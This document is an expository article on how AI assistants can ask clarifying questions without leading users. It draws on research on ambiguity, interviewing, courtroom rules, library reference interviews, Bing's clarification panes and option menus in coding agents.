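# How an AI system can ask clarifying questions without leading the user

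## Clarifying questions and the ways they can lead

A clarifying question is a question that an AI system asks to find out the intent behind a request, meaning what the user wants, including anything they left unsaid. Suppose a user attaches a forty-page document and writes "Make this report shorter". The user may want a one-page summary, the same content in tighter wording, or the same text without the appendix. The request doesn't specify which, so the system can ask. But the question can be leading, meaning that its wording, options or framing favours one answer regardless of the user's intent. A leading question here could push the user towards one of the three versions even if they had another in mind.

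Assistants built on large language models, the text-generating programs behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, constantly receive such requests. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) notes that users leave out details for brevity or by oversight. Models often respond by choosing one interpretation and answering it without telling the user that they have done so. Asking a clarifying question is the obvious remedy, and Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Is That Clear?* that assistants increasingly do this.

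What a system should ask depends on whether the request is ambiguous or underspecified. An ambiguous request has two or more distinct meanings, while an underspecified request has a clear meaning but omits details the system needs to carry it out as the user wants. "Make this report shorter" is ambiguous. "Cut this report to the journal's word limit" is underspecified because the system doesn't know the limit. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain that an ambiguous request leaves it uncertain which problem the user means to pose, whereas an underspecified request poses a clear problem but lacks information needed to solve it. They add that ambiguity tends to be visible because the competing readings are in the request, but nothing in the request marks a missing detail, and a model can fill the gap with an assumed value.

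Researchers distinguish ambiguity from underspecification in different ways. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) remove information from well-specified workplace tasks to see how AI agents cope. They classify "Write the summary." as underspecified, although the questions they attach to it (what summary, for whom, what length) seem to mix the two. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) treats ambiguity as a property of language itself and underspecification as a gap between a request and its context, so the same request can be underspecified in one conversation and complete in another. On that account, an earlier remark that nobody reads the appendix might make a clarifying question unnecessary.

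The distinction between ambiguous and underspecified requests is still worth keeping, because confusing the two can lead the user. A system that responds to "Make this report shorter" with "How long should the summary be?" has treated an ambiguous request as an underspecified one. It asks only for a length, and has already decided for the user that the report should be summarized rather than trimmed.

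### When to ask, what to ask, and how to use the answer

Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Clarify When Necessary*, split the handling of ambiguous requests into three decisions: when to ask, what to ask, and how to use the answer. In their notation, the user sends a request *x* with feasible outputs *Y* = {*y*₁, …, *y*ₖ}, one of which, *y*\*, matches the user's intent. The system may ask a question *q* with possible answers *A* = {*a*₁, …, *a*ₖ}, and the user gives the answer *a*\* that corresponds to that intent. In the running example, *k* is 3, and *Y* contains the summary, the tightened text and the report without its appendix.

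Whether to ask depends on how much an answer would improve the output. Many ambiguous requests have one reading that is much more likely than the others ("She's from Boston" seldom refers to Boston, Georgia), and asking about these only wastes the user's time. Zhang and Choi's method, Intent-Sim, has the model write a clarifying question and then answer it ten times in the user's place. The method groups answers that mean the same thing and computes the entropy of the groups, *H* = −Σ *p*(*c*) log *p*(*c*), where *p*(*c*) is the share of answers in group *c*. Higher entropy makes a stronger case for asking. In one example, a user asks how many Grammy Awards Whitney Houston has, and the model asks whether the user means awards won or nominations. The simulated answers split 80 to 20, which gives an entropy of 0.72 bits, compared with 1 bit for an even split and 0 for unanimous answers.

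For the decision of what to ask, the researchers don't propose or evaluate a new way of writing questions, because they want a stable basis for testing the other two decisions. Instead, they gave GPT-3.5 all the interpretations of each request and had it write a question that distinguishes them, with an answer for each. One question was "Are you referring to the Friday Night Lights film, book, or television series?" They call this method an oracle because it needs access to the interpretations, which a system in ordinary use would have to come up with itself.

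Using the answer means producing an output from the request, the question and the reply together. Models gained a good deal from this, but unevenly. GPT-3's score on ambiguous factual questions rose from 22.7 to 40.8 percent when every reading was weighted equally, but the Llama 2 models got worse at translation. These models are now old, and the figures matter less than the structure they come from.

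The system's choice of question affects how well it can use the answer. Zhang and Choi assume for simplicity that each possible answer matches exactly one feasible output. If that holds, the answer identifies the user's intent. A leading question breaks the match, because a user with any of the three intents may say "yes" to "You want a summary, right?" If the user didn't want a summary, the more faithfully the system follows that reply, the more likely it is to write the wrong document.

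Wording probably also affects the decision about when to ask, at least in a method like Intent-Sim, which simulates replies to one particular question. If that question mentions only a summary, most of the ten replies may be some version of yes, and the low entropy will make the request look hardly ambiguous.

### How a question leads

Researchers who interview people also try to avoid leading them, and courts restrict leading questions. Cairns-Lee, Lawley and Tosey (2022), in *Eliciting Interview Data Cleanly Through Minimising Leading Questions*, searched the literature on qualitative research and found little beyond the advice to avoid such questions. They used interview transcripts and theories of presupposition and metaphor to identify three features that make a question leading: content that the interviewer introduces, presupposition, and evaluation. *SparkMe* (2026), a paper on an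 AI interviewer, defines leading questions by the same features. For clarifying questions, it helps to distinguish six ways of leading.

A presupposition is something a question takes for granted, so that any direct answer accepts it. For example, "What should the summary focus on?" presupposes that there will be a summary, and a user who replies "the budget figures" has accepted one that nobody proposed. To refuse the summary, the user has to dispute the premise instead of answering, which is more work. Cairns-Lee and colleagues point out that people must go along with a presupposition, at least at first, to make sense of the question.

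A clarifying question can also lead by being phrased to get a yes, as in "You want a summary, right?" The proposal is explicit, but "right?" is a request for confirmation, so a user who wants something else has to contradict the system. This phrasing invites acquiescence, the tendency to agree with what a question proposes regardless of what one thinks.

A question without a tag can still lead the user. "Would you like a one-page summary?" is grammatically neutral, but it contains a single candidate answer, a possible answer that the system supplies in the question. The user then compares a summary with no summary, when it would be more useful to compare it with other changes, such as tightening the wording or adding a missing appendix. Someone who would have chosen tighter wording may find a summary acceptable and say yes.

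A list of candidate answers allows the comparison, provided the list is fair. "Shall I write a crisp one-page summary that people will actually read, or just trim the wording a bit?" is unfair because it omits the appendix and credits the summary with an advantage while belittling the alternative with "just" and "a bit." Zheng and colleagues guarded against uneven description in their experiment by stating a benefit and a downside for each option.

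Asking two questions in one causes a different problem. Suppose an AI system asks, "Should I tighten the wording and drop the appendix?" and the user only wants the appendix dropped. Neither "yes" nor "no" is accurate. The user is more likely to say "yes", because "no" would reject the change they want, but "yes" also approves a rewrite they don't want.

Finally, praising or approving an earlier answer can lead the user even when the next question is neutral. Suppose a user says, without much conviction, that some of the detail could perhaps go, and the system responds, "Exactly right, less detail is always better. What would you like me to do?" The question leaves every option open, but a user who now wants to keep all the content must contradict a remark the system has just praised. Cairns-Lee and colleagues list "Exactly right!" among their examples of evaluation, along with expressions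 of doubt such as "Really, nothing's changed?" They explain that evaluation may undermine people's confidence in their own experience and leave them more open to later leading. This explanation fits doubt better than praise, which seems more likely to lead people because they want to stay in agreement.

Taken strictly, their typology would class most clarifying questions as leading. Any term that the interviewee has not used counts as introduced content, so the question about *Friday Night Lights* leads with all three of its options. This is too strict for an assistant that has to complete a task, because an even list of the three ways to shorten a report introduces content without favouring any one answer. Their rating scale allows some leeway, since it separates mildly from strongly leading questions partly by whether the reply suggests that the person followed the interviewer.

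### How an answer can miss the intent

When a user's reply to a clarifying question doesn't match their original intent, the cause may be politeness, the options offered, or a change of mind prompted by the question.

In the simplest case, the user says yes out of politeness or to save time. The user still knows what they meant, but the "yes" ends the exchange. Cairns-Lee and colleagues find a probable case in a textbook interview about anger. The interviewer suggests to a young woman that she cools off by telling herself she will get away from her grandmother, and she says yes. Moments earlier, the woman had said she knew how to keep her mouth shut with her grandmother, so her "yes" to the interviewer may also be compliance.

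A clarifying question can also lead the user by omitting the answer they want. If a user wants the appendix removed but the system offers only a summary or tighter wording, the user may sincerely pick whichever is closer. An option such as "something else" would help this user, but it would do little for one who picks an offered answer out of politeness.

The hardest case is when the question changes what the user wants. For example, a user who came for tighter wording reads a question that mentions a crisp summary, and now wants a summary. The reply then matches the new wish but not the original one. Whether this is a failure is debatable, since a question can also remind people of something they would have wanted anyway. Common tests are least able to detect this case, because they often use a language model to simulate the user. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information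 Reasoning* (2026) tells the simulated user that it asked an ambiguous question and knows exactly what it meant, then has it judge the system's answer against that meaning. Because the meaning is fixed, a clarifying question cannot change what this simulated user wants.

The system receives the same "yes" in all three cases, so it cannot tell them apart. A user who agreed out of politeness or settled for the nearest option could still catch the mistake on seeing the result, but an experiment by Zheng and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that this will happen. Half of the 180 participants answered two clarifying questions before receiving a recommendation on an everyday decision, such as choosing a smart lock, and the other half received it at once. Two of the three recommendations that each person saw broke a stated requirement. Participants who had answered questions spent less time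 reviewing the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones. They also accepted a fault more often when it was in a part of the decision that a question had addressed. The questions were even-handed, so leading does not explain these results. The experiment cannot separate the effect of answering questions from that of receiving a recommendation fitted to the answers, but it suggests that users may not notice when they have given a wrong answer.

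### Specific questions, and leading by accident

A question can be specific without being leading if it presupposes only what the person has already said. *Developmental Differences in Children's Learning and Use of Forensic Ground Rules* describes interviewers who asked children about a staged event. "Which plaster did you choose?" was a permissible direct question, and the interviewers could build on what a child had already reported. Prompts that introduced information the child had not provided counted as suggestive and as interviewer error. The plaster question presupposes that the child chose a plaster, but it isn't leading if the child has already said so. Similarly, a system that receives "Cut this report to the journal's word limit" can ask "What is the word limit?" without leading the user, because the user has already mentioned the limit.

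A question's grammatical type also doesn't determine whether it leads. Users answer an open question in their own words, and a closed question with yes or no or by choosing from given options. "What should the summary focus on?" is an open question that leads. Cairns-Lee and colleagues give "is there anything else about that?" as an example of a closed question that does not lead.

A question can lead without anyone intending it to. The anger interview comes from a textbook that presents it as a model of open-ended interviewing, and its author presumably did not mean to lead. A language model can also lead unintentionally, by leaving out a reading that it does not produce. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the answers that a question admits from those that a given model can supply. Its example is "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?", which has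 one answer for the 1967 film and another for the 2016 film. A model that knows about only one film can offer only one reading. On a set of ambiguous factual questions, even the strongest model tested fell well short of the average number of valid answers. The paper is not about leading, but its results imply that a list of options can be incomplete because the model could not produce the missing ones.

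A model can also lead users by asking the same kind of question out of habit. *Clarify-Then-Search* (2026) tested models that could ask one question before a web search, and found that the share of questions about location ranged from 14 percent for Kimi to 50 percent for Gemini. When a question asked only about location, the simulated user had to answer "unknown" in 75 to 87 percent of cases, because the hidden intent contained no location. A real person might well name a country because the system asked for one, and so narrow the search in a way they never intended.

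Intending not to lead is therefore a weak safeguard. Cairns-Lee, Lawley and Tosey (2021) make this point about human interviewers, who compose many of their questions on the spot and are likely to lead when they do. They recommend rating the questions an interviewer actually asked. The same advice applies to a language model, which also composes its questions during the conversation, because an instruction not to lead is no evidence of whether the model's questions are leading.

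## Ask open questions in neutral words

The most cautious way for a system to ask a clarifying question is to leave out its own guesses. It can ask an open question, such as "What do you need the shorter version for?", without mentioning a summary or the appendix. The wording also has to be neutral. "What should the summary focus on?" is an open question, but it leads the user by assuming they want a summary. Much of the case for asking neutral, open questions comes from courts and libraries, where people who ask questions professionally have long worried about suggesting the answers.

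### Friendly and hostile witnesses

In an American trial, the lawyer who calls a witness questions them first, on direct examination, and the opposing lawyer then cross-examines them. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 611(c), as reproduced by Justia, lawyers should not ask leading questions on direct examination "except as necessary to develop the witness's testimony". Courts should ordinarily allow leading questions on cross-examination and when a lawyer calls a hostile witness, the opposing party, or someone identified with that party, such as an employee.

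The difference depends on how easily each witness gives in to suggestion. A friendly witness wants to help the side that called them, so a lawyer who asks "The light was red, wasn't it?" may get a yes whatever the witness remembers. A hostile witness has a motive to resist. vLex's *§ 20.03 Leading Questions*, part of a guide to evidence law, gives the example of a patient who sues a doctor for malpractice and whose lawyer calls the doctor as a witness. The doctor's own lawyer then cross-examines the doctor. Lawyers may normally ask leading questions during cross-examination, but here the court should not permit them, because the doctor is friendly to the lawyer asking.

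A user answering a helpful assistant is much more like the doctor questioned by their own lawyer than like a hostile witness. They came for help, assume the assistant is trying to give it, and have no reason to distrust its suggestions. Unlike many witnesses, the user has a reason to correct a bad suggestion, because they have to live with the wrong document. But this only helps if they notice the mistake. The user also has no opposing lawyer, as a witness does, to object to a question like "You want a summary, right?" before they answer it.

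The rule is limited as evidence because it reflects what courts presume about suggestion, not a count of how many witnesses give in to it. It also has exceptions that an assistant's designer would want to copy. vLex's *§ 20.08 Key Points* lists preliminary matters among the subjects on which a lawyer may lead a friendly witness. An assistant could likewise ask "You want to keep it in English, right?", because the answer is hardly in doubt. The exception for developing testimony presumably covers witnesses who can't give their account without help, and some users have the same difficulty.

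### The reference interview

Librarians, like AI assistants, start with a short request from someone whose purpose they don't know. They call the conversation that follows a reference interview. The classic account is Robert Taylor's *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries* (1968). Taylor taped interviews of sixty to ninety minutes with librarians and information specialists about how they find out what people want. He distinguished four levels of need, which the running example can illustrate.

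| Level | Taylor's description | A user with a forty-page report |
|---|---|---|
| Visceral need | A need the person has but can't express, perhaps only a vague dissatisfaction | Feels uneasy about sending the report to the board |
| Conscious need | An ill-defined description in the person's head | Thinks that the board will get lost in it |
| Formalized need | A rational statement of the question | Wants the board to be able to check the budget in ten minutes |
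| Compromised need | The question as the person puts it to the system | Types "Make this report shorter" |

The last level is a compromise because the person recasts the question to fit what they expect the system to deliver. People ask a library for a book or an address because libraries provide those things. One of Taylor's librarians received a request for a copy of *Aviation Week* that turned into work on a company's proposal about commercial aviation. Another had to check whether a certain place existed and ended up searching for material on rat repellents. "Make this report shorter" may be a similar request. The user names an operation they know an assistant can perform but leaves out the problem it should solve.

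According to Taylor, a skilled librarian works back from the compromised need to the formalized one, and sometimes to the conscious one. He found that librarians collect five kinds of information on the way: the subject, the person's objective, their background, how the request fits the library's files, and what sort of answer the person would accept. He thought the objective was probably the most critical, because people who can't define what they want can often explain why they need it. Open questions are therefore useful even when there is no risk of suggestion, because even a fair list of ways to shorten the report keeps the conversation at the level of the compromised need.

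Dervin and Dewdney (1986), in *Neutral questioning*, proposed a technique for getting below that level, drawing on thirteen years of research that treated looking for information as an attempt to make sense of a situation. A librarian using the technique asks about the person's situation, what is missing, and how the person intends to use the answer. For the report, an assistant could ask, in the same order, "What's happening with this report?", "What would a shorter version do for you that this one doesn't?", and "What will you do with the shorter version?" Radford and Connaway (2007), in *Are We Getting Warmer?*, quote a question about use from a library's chat service: "How are you hoping to use this information?"

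All three questions about the report assume only that there is a report and that it should be shorter, which the user has already said. "Why do you want it shorter?" would get much of the same information, but *Asking Why Questions in the Reference Interview* warns that "why" is ambiguous and can provoke unproductive or even hostile replies. The person may hear a demand to justify the request. The article recommends that librarians give some context for the question or use neutral questioning instead.

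Suppose the user answers, "The board will want to check the budget against the tables at the back." The tables are in the appendix, so the appendix has to stay, and a one-page summary looks unlikely. The user has ruled out two of the three readings without hearing about any of them. But if the user says only "It's for the board", the system has to guess what boards like and may well choose a summary. Zhang and Choi's assumption that each answer matches exactly one output fails here even though the question was neutral. Asking about purpose therefore moves some of the risk from the wording of the question to the system's inference from the answer, which the user can't see unless the system reports it.

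A system can ask an open question even if it doesn't know everything the user might mean. Ohio Library Council's *Module 2*, a training course, points out that a librarian needs to know something about a subject to ask a leading question about it, but not to ask "Can you tell me more about that?" The course also warns that patrons who hear a set of options may feel obliged to pick one. If a language model knows of only one of two films with a snake in them, it can't list the other, but a user who answers in their own words can name it.

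Taylor wrote that there were no quantitative data on reference interviews. A later field experiment in three public libraries in Ontario tested neutral questioning by training some librarians in it, training others in a set of counselling skills, and leaving a third group untrained. Users rated the answers from librarians trained in neutral questioning as significantly more helpful. This is encouraging, but the experiment involved only 24 librarians and measured whether the answers were helpful, not whether the questions distorted anything. Those trained in neutral questioning may have done better because they asked about purpose, and neutral wording may have added little.

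In one exchange from Taylor's interviews, narrow questions that each offered a single answer did no harm, because the man being asked knew exactly what he wanted. He had requested material on "contact terminals", and the librarian, who had experience in radio engineering, guessed that he meant spring terminals. He said no. The librarian guessed soldered terminals, and he said no again and explained that he meant the wrapped type. Taylor had chosen specialized libraries partly because their users are motivated and critical and have an idea of what they will accept. Such users can resist a suggestion as well as a hostile witness can, though for a different reason. Someone who has only reached the stage of a conscious need probably can't, and a request like "Make this report shorter" could come from either kind of user.

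### Open questions from a language model

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) reports the first large comparison of open and yes/no questions that is relevant to AI systems. It used GPT-4 to question people about their preferences. That model is now long out of date, but few experiments since have put both kinds of question to so many real people. The 388 participants each spent up to five minutes on one of three topics: which online articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and what a valid email address looks like. GPT-4 asked 81 of them open questions and 80 of them yes/no questions, and had another 80 judge cases it invented. Another 86 described their preferences in writing without being asked questions, and the remaining 61 labelled existing news articles.

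The participants then judged a set of new cases, and GPT-4 tried to predict their judgements from what they had told it. Each prediction's score, *p*(correct), is the probability the model gave to the answer the person chose. If it put the chance of a "yes" at 0.8, it scored 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 when they said no. The researchers recalculated this score minute by minute, plotted the gain over a prediction made without any information, and took the area under the curve, so learning quickly raised a method's result.

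Yes/no questions beat the participants' own written descriptions on every topic, although the groups were too small to establish this for the moral one. Open questions did especially well on articles, where they clearly outperformed labelling existing articles. In the peer-reviewed version, which has the same title (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), open questions matched written descriptions on the moral topic and outperformed all the methods without model-written questions on the other two. Written descriptions were easy to beat on the email topic because describing a valid address made GPT-4's predictions slightly worse than giving it no information at all. Neither open nor yes/no questions did significantly better on that topic than asking nothing.

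Neither version shows whether open or yes/no questions are better. The researchers tested whether each kind of model-written question differed significantly from the older methods, but didn't report tests between the two kinds. The yes/no questions also weren't fully closed, because participants could write as much as they liked. When GPT-4 asked one participant whether to allow subdomains and special characters such as "+" and "_", the participant said yes, then excluded the plus sign and accepted the underscore. Yes and no buttons alone would not have captured that exception. This may be the most useful detail in the experiment for a designer, since it suggests that a free text box reduces the harm of a closed question.

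The open questions were not always neutral. GPT-4 asked one participant which online communities they actively took part in and what drew them there, which assumed they took part in some. Another question covered both numbers and capital letters in email addresses, and the participant addressed only the capitals. The researchers had told GPT-4 to make its questions informative, short and free of jargon, but had not told it to avoid assumptions.

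They checked whether talking to the model changed what people wanted. For each new case, they compared the share of "yes" judgements among people who had answered GPT-4's questions with the share among people who had only written a description, and saw no effect. This is only mildly reassuring, because group shares can stay level while some people move towards "yes" and others towards "no", and because the model had no particular answer to promote. People's taste in articles is also older and probably firmer than a half-formed wish about a report.

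### Vague replies, and narrow questions that follow

The main objection to open questions, which Li and colleagues note, is that they can be too broad or too difficult to answer. Their participants generally rated answering yes/no questions or judging cases as less mentally demanding than writing a description, which is the most open task. A busy user who is asked what a shorter version would do for them may just repeat that they want it shorter.

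A full reply in the user's own words can also be a poor guide to what they want. The participants who wrote descriptions rated how well they had covered their preferences on a scale from 1 to 7. For articles, the average rating fell from 5.3 when they finished writing to 3.9 after they saw the articles they had to judge. One person wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk" but later accepted one that ended in ".edu". They had not thought of universities, and a question that mentioned ".edu" would have helped.

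Librarians don't rely on open questions alone either. In *Questions in Reference Interviews*, White classified 610 questions from interviews held before database searches. About half were verification questions, which ask the other person to confirm something, and both librarians and clients mostly asked for short answers. These figures suggest that interviews made up entirely of open questions are rare in practice. They don't show that narrow questions work better, because some librarians may lead more than their training recommends, and a verification question late in an interview may only repeat what the client has said.

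Older conversational software also had to ask narrow questions because it could handle only a limited range of replies. Google's design guidance for such software advises against asking a question if the system isn't prepared to handle the answer, and notes that the phrasing of a question sets people's expectations of what they can say. A voice assistant with a fixed set of commands had to keep those expectations low. This constraint has mostly gone, because a language model can make some sense of almost any reply. Its designers can therefore choose the form of a question mainly for its effect on the user.

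Defenders of open questions answer the objection by putting the questions in order. Le Moyne College Library advises staff to begin with paraphrase and open questions and clarify details later. The Association of Research Libraries' *SPEC Kit 296* describes a final check before the search, when the librarian asks the patron to confirm the whole request. In its example, the librarian says that the patron must be looking for articles by Eleanor Roosevelt in a miners' union journal from the Great Depression. On its own, this would be an extremely leading question. But if the patron has already supplied the author, the journal and the period, the question adds nothing new, and the librarian can trust a "yes".

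Researchers at Google have trained a language model to follow a similar order. Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025), in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, call the result funnel questions, because they start broad and become narrower. The training data come from taking apart finished profiles of people's taste in films:

1. A large model sorts the entries in a profile from general, such as favourite genres, to specific, such as an interest in animated musicals, and writes questions that the entries answer.
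2. A program removes the answer to the most specific question from the profile, then the answer to the next most specific, until the profile is empty.
3. At each step, the program pairs what is left of the profile with the question whose answer it has just removed.
4. A smaller model, Gemma 7B, learns from these pairs to read a partial profile and ask the next question.

In use, the trained model works in the opposite direction. It starts from an empty profile and asks general questions, such as "What kind of movie genres do you like?", before asking about details. In a test, the researchers allowed it ten questions to a simulated user, which could look up its answers in the full profile. They then compared the wording of the rebuilt profile with the original using ROUGE and BLEU, two standard measures of overlap that run from 0 to 1. Training raised the ROUGE score from 0.40 to 0.68 and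 the BLEU score from 0.28 to 0.49.

They also checked whether the questions formed a funnel. For each topic they computed an average position, WR = Σ *i* · *p*(*i*), where *p*(*i*) is the probability that the topic comes up in the *i*-th question. A topic that came up first in half the conversations and second in the other half would have a WR of 1.5. Genre, film era and decade came up early, directors and visual style later, and humour and atmosphere near the end.

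These results show that a model can learn to ask in this order, but they give little evidence about whether the order itself helps. The trained model was compared with a Gemma model that had no such training, so it may have done better because it had learned which topics appear in film profiles. Comparing it with a model trained on the same questions in shuffled order would have helped separate the two explanations. The test also can't detect leading, because the simulated user's preferences are fixed. A funnel doesn't guarantee open questions either, since one of the paper's examples is "Do you like action movies?"

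A narrow question can safely follow an open one if it builds on the user's answer. If the user has said that the board will check the budget against the tables, the system can ask "Should all the tables stay in?" because the user brought up the tables. But if the user has said only "Be shorter", asking "Would a one-page summary work?" is as leading as it would have been at the start, because the user didn't suggest that format, and they have also used a turn answering the open question.

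Asking an open question before suggesting possibilities protects people who can give a useful answer, but does much less for those who can't. The second group may need more protection, because people who struggle to describe what they want probably have less settled intentions and are easier to sway. The open question still gives them a chance to speak first, and a vague reply is a reason for the system to put little weight on a later "yes". But the system will have to suggest some possibilities, and for these users, offering a complete set and describing each one evenly matters more than asking an open question first.

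## Offer likely answers to choose from

A system can also list possible answers with its question. When a user writes "Make this report shorter", it can ask "What kind of shorter version do you want?" and offer three options: a one-page summary, tighter wording, or no appendix. The user clicks one and the system starts work.

The main argument for a menu of likely answers is that people recognize what they want more easily than they describe it. A user may struggle to say what is wrong with a forty-page report but see at once that removing the appendix would fix it. The participant in Li and colleagues' experiment who forgot about ".edu" addresses is another example.

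Options also show the user what the system can do. Someone who thinks of an assistant mainly as a summarizer may ask for a summary, much as Taylor's library patrons fitted their requests to what they expected of the library. Seeing "no appendix" on the list could correct that expectation.

Clicking an option is also faster than typing an answer. In *Contextual Response Interpretation for Automated Structured Interviews*, Sahijwani, Dhole and colleagues (2023) had people answer the same questions about skin and hair care twice, first by typing and then by choosing options. Typing took much longer than clicking, although people needed about 11 seconds either way before they began to answer. Typed answers could also be less informative than the options. When asked "What kind of hair day are you having today?", people tended to type something like "good" or "not bad".

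It is less clear how much trouble people have with open questions. In *What Do Open-Ended Questions Measure?*, Geer (1988) found that almost everyone in a set of political surveys answered them, and that the few who didn't seemed uninterested in the topic, not unable to reply. In a later experiment, *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?*, Geer (1991) found that open answers did, on balance, reflect people's important concerns. Political opinions may be easier to put into words than a wish about a document. But menus can be risky when users are as uninterested as those few respondents, because someone who doesn't care enough to explain what they want can still click an option, and the system will treat that click as their intent.

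### Clarification panes in web search

The largest body of data on such menus comes from Bing, Microsoft's search engine. In *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification*, Microsoft researchers Zamani, Mitra and colleagues (2020) studied Bing's clarification pane, a box between the search bar and the results that showed a question and two to five short answers side by side. Clicking an answer started a new search. The researchers analysed 74.6 million displays of the pane for 5.5 million different queries. They reported engagement, the share of displays that led to a click, relative to the average.

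Engagement varied greatly with the question template. Bing often used "What would you like to know about ___?" because it fits almost any query, but it drew relatively few clicks. More specific questions, such as "Who are you shopping for?", drew many more. The largest difference, about 500 percent, was between "What are you trying to do?" and "Which ___ do you mean?" The wording may not explain all of the variation, because each template appeared with different queries. Someone looking for a present may be more likely to click than someone looking up a fact, whatever the question.

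The number of options mattered much less. Panes with two answers drew 5 percent fewer clicks than average, panes with three drew 5 percent more, and panes with four or five drew 3 percent more. Zamani and colleagues suggest that two answers don't always cover every aspect of a query.

People also clicked on the pane about half as often after ambiguous queries, where an assistant would seem to need it most, as after faceted ones. A faceted query has a single meaning but several aspects the searcher might care about. The researchers think one meaning of an ambiguous query usually dominates and the top results already cover it, so people skip the pane. Users of an assistant that waits for an answer before doing anything might behave differently, because they have no results to skip to.

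These figures don't measure whether the answer people clicked matched their intent. Some people may have clicked another answer because the right one was missing. Three trained annotators rated the panes for 2,000 queries, after looking through several pages of results for each query to see what people might mean by it. They rated 6.4 percent of the panes "good" and 86.5 percent "fair", mostly because they could point to an intent that the pane left out. If 100 people see a pane that covers what 80 of them want, those 80 might click the right answer and 10 of the others might click the nearest one. The log would then contain 90 clicks, with no way to tell which 10 didn't match the person's intent.

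An answer's position can also attract clicks. To isolate this effect, Zamani and colleagues compared panes that had the same query, question and answers, but with two neighbouring answers swapped. They counted how often an answer had a higher click rate when it was one place further left. If position made no difference, this would happen about 50 percent of the time.

| Answers in the pane | First and second place | Second and third place | Third and fourth place | Fourth and fifth place |
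|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56.3% | | | |
| 3 | 56.2% | 57.9% | | |
| 4 | 47.3% | 57.6% | 55.6% | |
| 5 | 48.5% | 52.3% | 53.5% | 49.8% |

Moving an answer to the left usually helped it, but the first place had no advantage over the second in panes with four or five answers. Zamani and colleagues attribute this to the size of the answers, which strongly predicted clicks, and conclude that larger answers attract more clicks. The direction of this effect is less certain than its strength, because the sign they report seems to conflict with their definition of the size difference. The percentages also count how often a better position helped, not how many clicks it gained, but some people evidently clicked an answer because of its position.

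The data on what happened after people clicked are equally hard to interpret. Searches in which people used the pane showed 16.6 percent less dissatisfaction than Bing's overall figure, measured by signs such as a quick rewording of the query. But Bing showed the pane only for some queries, and the researchers caution that the comparison isn't fully representative. In 7.3 percent of interactions with the pane, people clicked more than one answer. Zamani and colleagues interpret this as exploration, though some of these people may have chosen the wrong answer first. A second click takes a searcher a few seconds, but someone whose assistant has rewritten forty pages in the wrong way loses much more time.

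Later research suggests that the questions people click aren't necessarily the ones they find useful. In *Clarifying the Path to User Satisfaction*, Rahmani, Wang and colleagues (2024) analysed human ratings of clarifying questions in two datasets built from Bing. "What would you like to know about ___?" had drawn few clicks, but 94 percent of its ratings were "good" in one dataset and 75 percent in the other. "Who are you shopping for?" had drawn many clicks, but it appeared in only one dataset, where 57 percent of its ratings were "good". However, the ratings of individual templates are unreliable. "What are you trying to do?" had no good ratings in one dataset and only good ratings in the other, which suggests that there were very few examples of it.

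Longer menus also received better ratings. In the larger set of ratings, the share of "good" panes rose from 65 percent with two answers to 85 percent with five. This supports offering more than two options, and Rahmani and colleagues give the same reason as Zamani and colleagues, that two answers cover too little. But a usefulness rating, like a click, doesn't record what a particular searcher wanted or whether the options included it.

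### Menus in AI products

AI agents now use similar menus. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a tool called AskUserQuestion. According to Anthropic's documentation, the model can ask one to four questions at a time, each with two to four options, and can let the user select more than one option. The model writes both the questions and the options. It can also attach a preview to an option, such as a mock-up of a page layout, which helps when something is easier to judge by sight.

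The minimum of two options prevents the tool from offering only one answer. The maximum of four keeps the menu quick to read, but the model must leave some readings out when a request has five or more. The model can also offer only the readings it generates, and Tang and colleagues found that these can be too few.

Users can type their own answers, but not every application offers this automatically. The documentation says that the model's options "won't always cover what users want" and tells developers using the tool to add an "Other" choice that accepts typed answers. Claude Code itself always includes "Other", according to an unofficial copy of the program's code posted as *source dump of claude code*. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, gives the model more freedom. Its *ASK_USER_TOOL_DESCRIPTION* allows fully open questions as well as menus, which always include "Other".

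Anthropic's documentation of the tool doesn't mention recommended options. The unofficial copy, however, tells the model to start the list with any option it recommends and add "(Recommended)" to the label. OpenClaw, another AI agent, gives its model the same instruction in its public documentation. The sample answer there, to a question about where to deploy software, is "Staging (Recommended)".

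A recommendation can be appropriate when the user has to choose between technical options. A programmer who has no view on databases may want to know which one the model would pick, and the label makes that preference open. But a recommendation doesn't belong on a question about what the user meant. Only the user knows whether "shorter" meant a summary, so "One-page summary (Recommended)" adds no expertise and favors one reading by listing it first and endorsing it. Neither instruction distinguishes between these two kinds of question, although OpenClaw's limits the model to asking about decisions that belong to the user.

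Designers also have to decide what happens if the user doesn't answer. Claude Code's menus used to continue without an answer after a while, but Anthropic announced in a release note that they would no longer do so by default. Users can still set a time limit. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.200 to v2.1.201 Major Updates* (2026) explains that when time runs out, the program continues with whatever the user has selected, if anything, and not with the recommended option. Otherwise, the model would treat the user's absence as agreement with its own suggestion.

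### What lists do to survey answers

Survey researchers have compared open and closed questions for decades, and they can give the two versions to similar groups of people, which the Bing researchers couldn't do. Schuman and Presser (1977), in *Question Wording as an Independent Variable in Survey Analysis*, reported experiments of this kind on national samples. The choice between an open and a closed question affected how many people gave each answer, and it could also change how strongly answers appeared to be related to education. If the same is true of menus, they influence some users more than others, and a designer can't correct for this by discounting every click equally.

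Schuman and Presser say in their later book, quoted by Rosenfeld Media, that their results "fail to provide strong support for the superiority of open questions". But they also call it a serious mistake to drop open questions entirely, and recommend comparing open and closed versions when developing a new question. Effortmark's *Book review* (2011) draws the practical lesson that researchers should start with open questions and test a lot.

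An assistant's designers could follow this advice for common requests. They could ask many users what they meant by "make this shorter" and build the menu from the replies. They can't do this for a request that nobody has made before, so the model has to write untested options on the spot.

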